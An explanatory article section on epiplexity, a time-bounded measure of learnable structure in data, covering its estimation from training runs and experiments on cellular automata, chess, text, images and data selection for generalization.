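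The last result is that a model trained to give data a high probability can at best match the process that generated the data, because no model can beat the true distribution on average. Even when that process is simple, predicting its output can take methods that the process never used. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by any amount, but they have not proved it.

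### Epiplexity, depth and sophistication

Logical depth is evidence of a long computation, but it hardly distinguishes the automaton from the slow string $s$. Both take $2^{40}$ steps to produce from a 100-bit program, and both keep that depth over hundreds of thousands of significance levels. Epiplexity measures what an observer who cannot rerun the computation can still learn from the result. With a limit of $2^{30}$ steps, the automaton has 5,000 bits of epiplexity and $s$ has almost none, because nothing short of the full computation helps to predict $s$.

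Sophistication also measures the length of a model, but it allows unlimited time, so it would reduce the automaton to at most its 100-bit program. Adding a time limit to sophistication fails because a short interpreter with a built-in timer could serve as the model for every string. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring the model to calculate probabilities. The timed interpreter can turn random input into samples quickly, but calculating the probability of one output is slow because it means adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to it.

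### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and encoding data with it takes about $2N$ more per token. They train networks of many sizes and, for each computing budget, pick the one with the shortest total description. Training counts against the budget, unlike in the formal definition.

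Storing every parameter would greatly exaggerate the length of the model, so the model is described by the training run that produced it. The simple method, *prequential* estimation, uses the loss, the number of bits the network needs to encode each new token before training on it. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits to 4 over a million tokens, that area is a triangle, and the estimate is three million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once.

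This estimate is only a heuristic. It subtracts the description length of the data given the model from the description length of the data and model together. This relies on symmetry of information, which probably fails under a time limit.

The more rigorous method is *requential* coding, which *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) set out in full in July. A teacher network trains on the real data. A student network generates candidate samples from its own distribution, using a pseudorandom generator with a shared seed, and the encoder picks one so that the choices follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the chosen sample, and the code records only that sample's number. The number is short if the two distributions are similar, because almost any candidate will do. Otherwise it takes about as many bits as the *KL divergence*, the average number of extra bits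 needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. Anyone with the list of numbers can repeat the student's training exactly, so the list is a complete description of the student.

The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. Qiu and colleagues point out that requential coding also has a flaw, which is that the code only gets longer during training, even when the network forgets what it learned earlier.

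### Automata, hidden bits and chess

In the first experiment, networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later under one of three cellular automaton rules. The test data contained 100 million tokens. Rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern, gave little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Rule 30 gave the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under Rule 54, whose patterns include moving structures that collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high.

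These figures depend heavily on the choice of neural networks. Running a rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, so an ordinary program could compute the whole test set in about five billion updates, within seconds. Because the formal definition allows any program, all three rules have the epiplexity of a short simulator and no entropy, at smaller compute budgets than the networks used. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error and expect that in most cases it does not change the results qualitatively, but here it does.

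A second experiment on Rule 54 shows the same dependence. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. At low compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to run the rule, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out rows 8, 16 or 32 steps apart gave no advantage.

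One experiment tested the point about detective novels by running Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the networks. Hiding cells hardly lengthens the program that generates the data. The networks' loss settled at the number of hidden bits, which is the best possible. As that number grew, the compute needed to reach this loss rose exponentially, and epiplexity rose too. A similar experiment hid some of the probabilities used to generate random sequences of eight symbols. The networks learned to use the probabilities they were given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when all or none of the probabilities were hidden, because each of those cases needs only one of the two methods.

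One experiment tested the effect of data order by training networks of 1 to 160 million parameters on five billion tokens of chess games. Each game listed either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to predict, and it raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, except at small compute budgets, where the two orders gave similar results. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks from both orders solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. That task also presents the position first, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gain.

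### Text and images

At a budget of $6 \cdot 10^{18}$ operations, five billion tokens of web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repeating strings.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use published formulas for how the loss falls with more data. If the loss above its floor shrinks like $(D_0/D)^\beta$, the prequential area for a dataset of $D$ tokens approaches

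$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\,\beta}\,D^{\,1-\beta}$$

as compute grows. For a trillion tokens of text, the published constants give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of the total information. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32 images they give about 5 billion bits. Slow, steady improvement therefore counts as a sign of rich data. A network that learned the same things from fewer examples would get a lower figure, so the estimate partly measures how inefficient training is.

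Epiplexity also depends on what information the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Networks trained on data with more epiplexity may learn methods they can reuse on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, but they offer some evidence of a connection. A method called ADO steers training towards the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. It had improved results on new tasks in an earlier experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and Finzi and colleagues found that it had also raised epiplexity.

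*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) weakens this evidence. It reports that training only on ordinary web pages, the largest part of the same text collection, beat ADO. The amount of web text a method chose predicted its results, so ADO's advantage may have had little to do with structure as such.

They also tested the idea directly, training one network on each of the five largest parts of the collection. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on new tasks ($r = 0.88$), though five points are very few. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that neither estimator can provide a signal for each batch of training data using little compute, so Su and colleagues used a rougher stand-in to choose what to train on next. On a more balanced collection, their method's average accuracy with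 1.3 billion parameters was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for ADO and 42.2% with no selection. With 124 million parameters, it tied with ADO.

The same group rewarded a text generator for raising a learner's epiplexity. Training on its output raised the learner's average score on language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but training on an unrewarded generator's output raised it to 76.0.

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two datasets to separate total structure from structure useful for a later task. One had an elaborate, predictable background and few clues relevant to the task, and the other had a simpler background and many clues. Li's measure of structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but networks trained on the second did better on the task in two of them. Li measured structure by the lowest loss a network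 reached, which reflects how predictable the data are but not how much the network had to learn to predict them. The experiment therefore does not test epiplexity itself. Such a test would have to compare the areas under the two loss curves.
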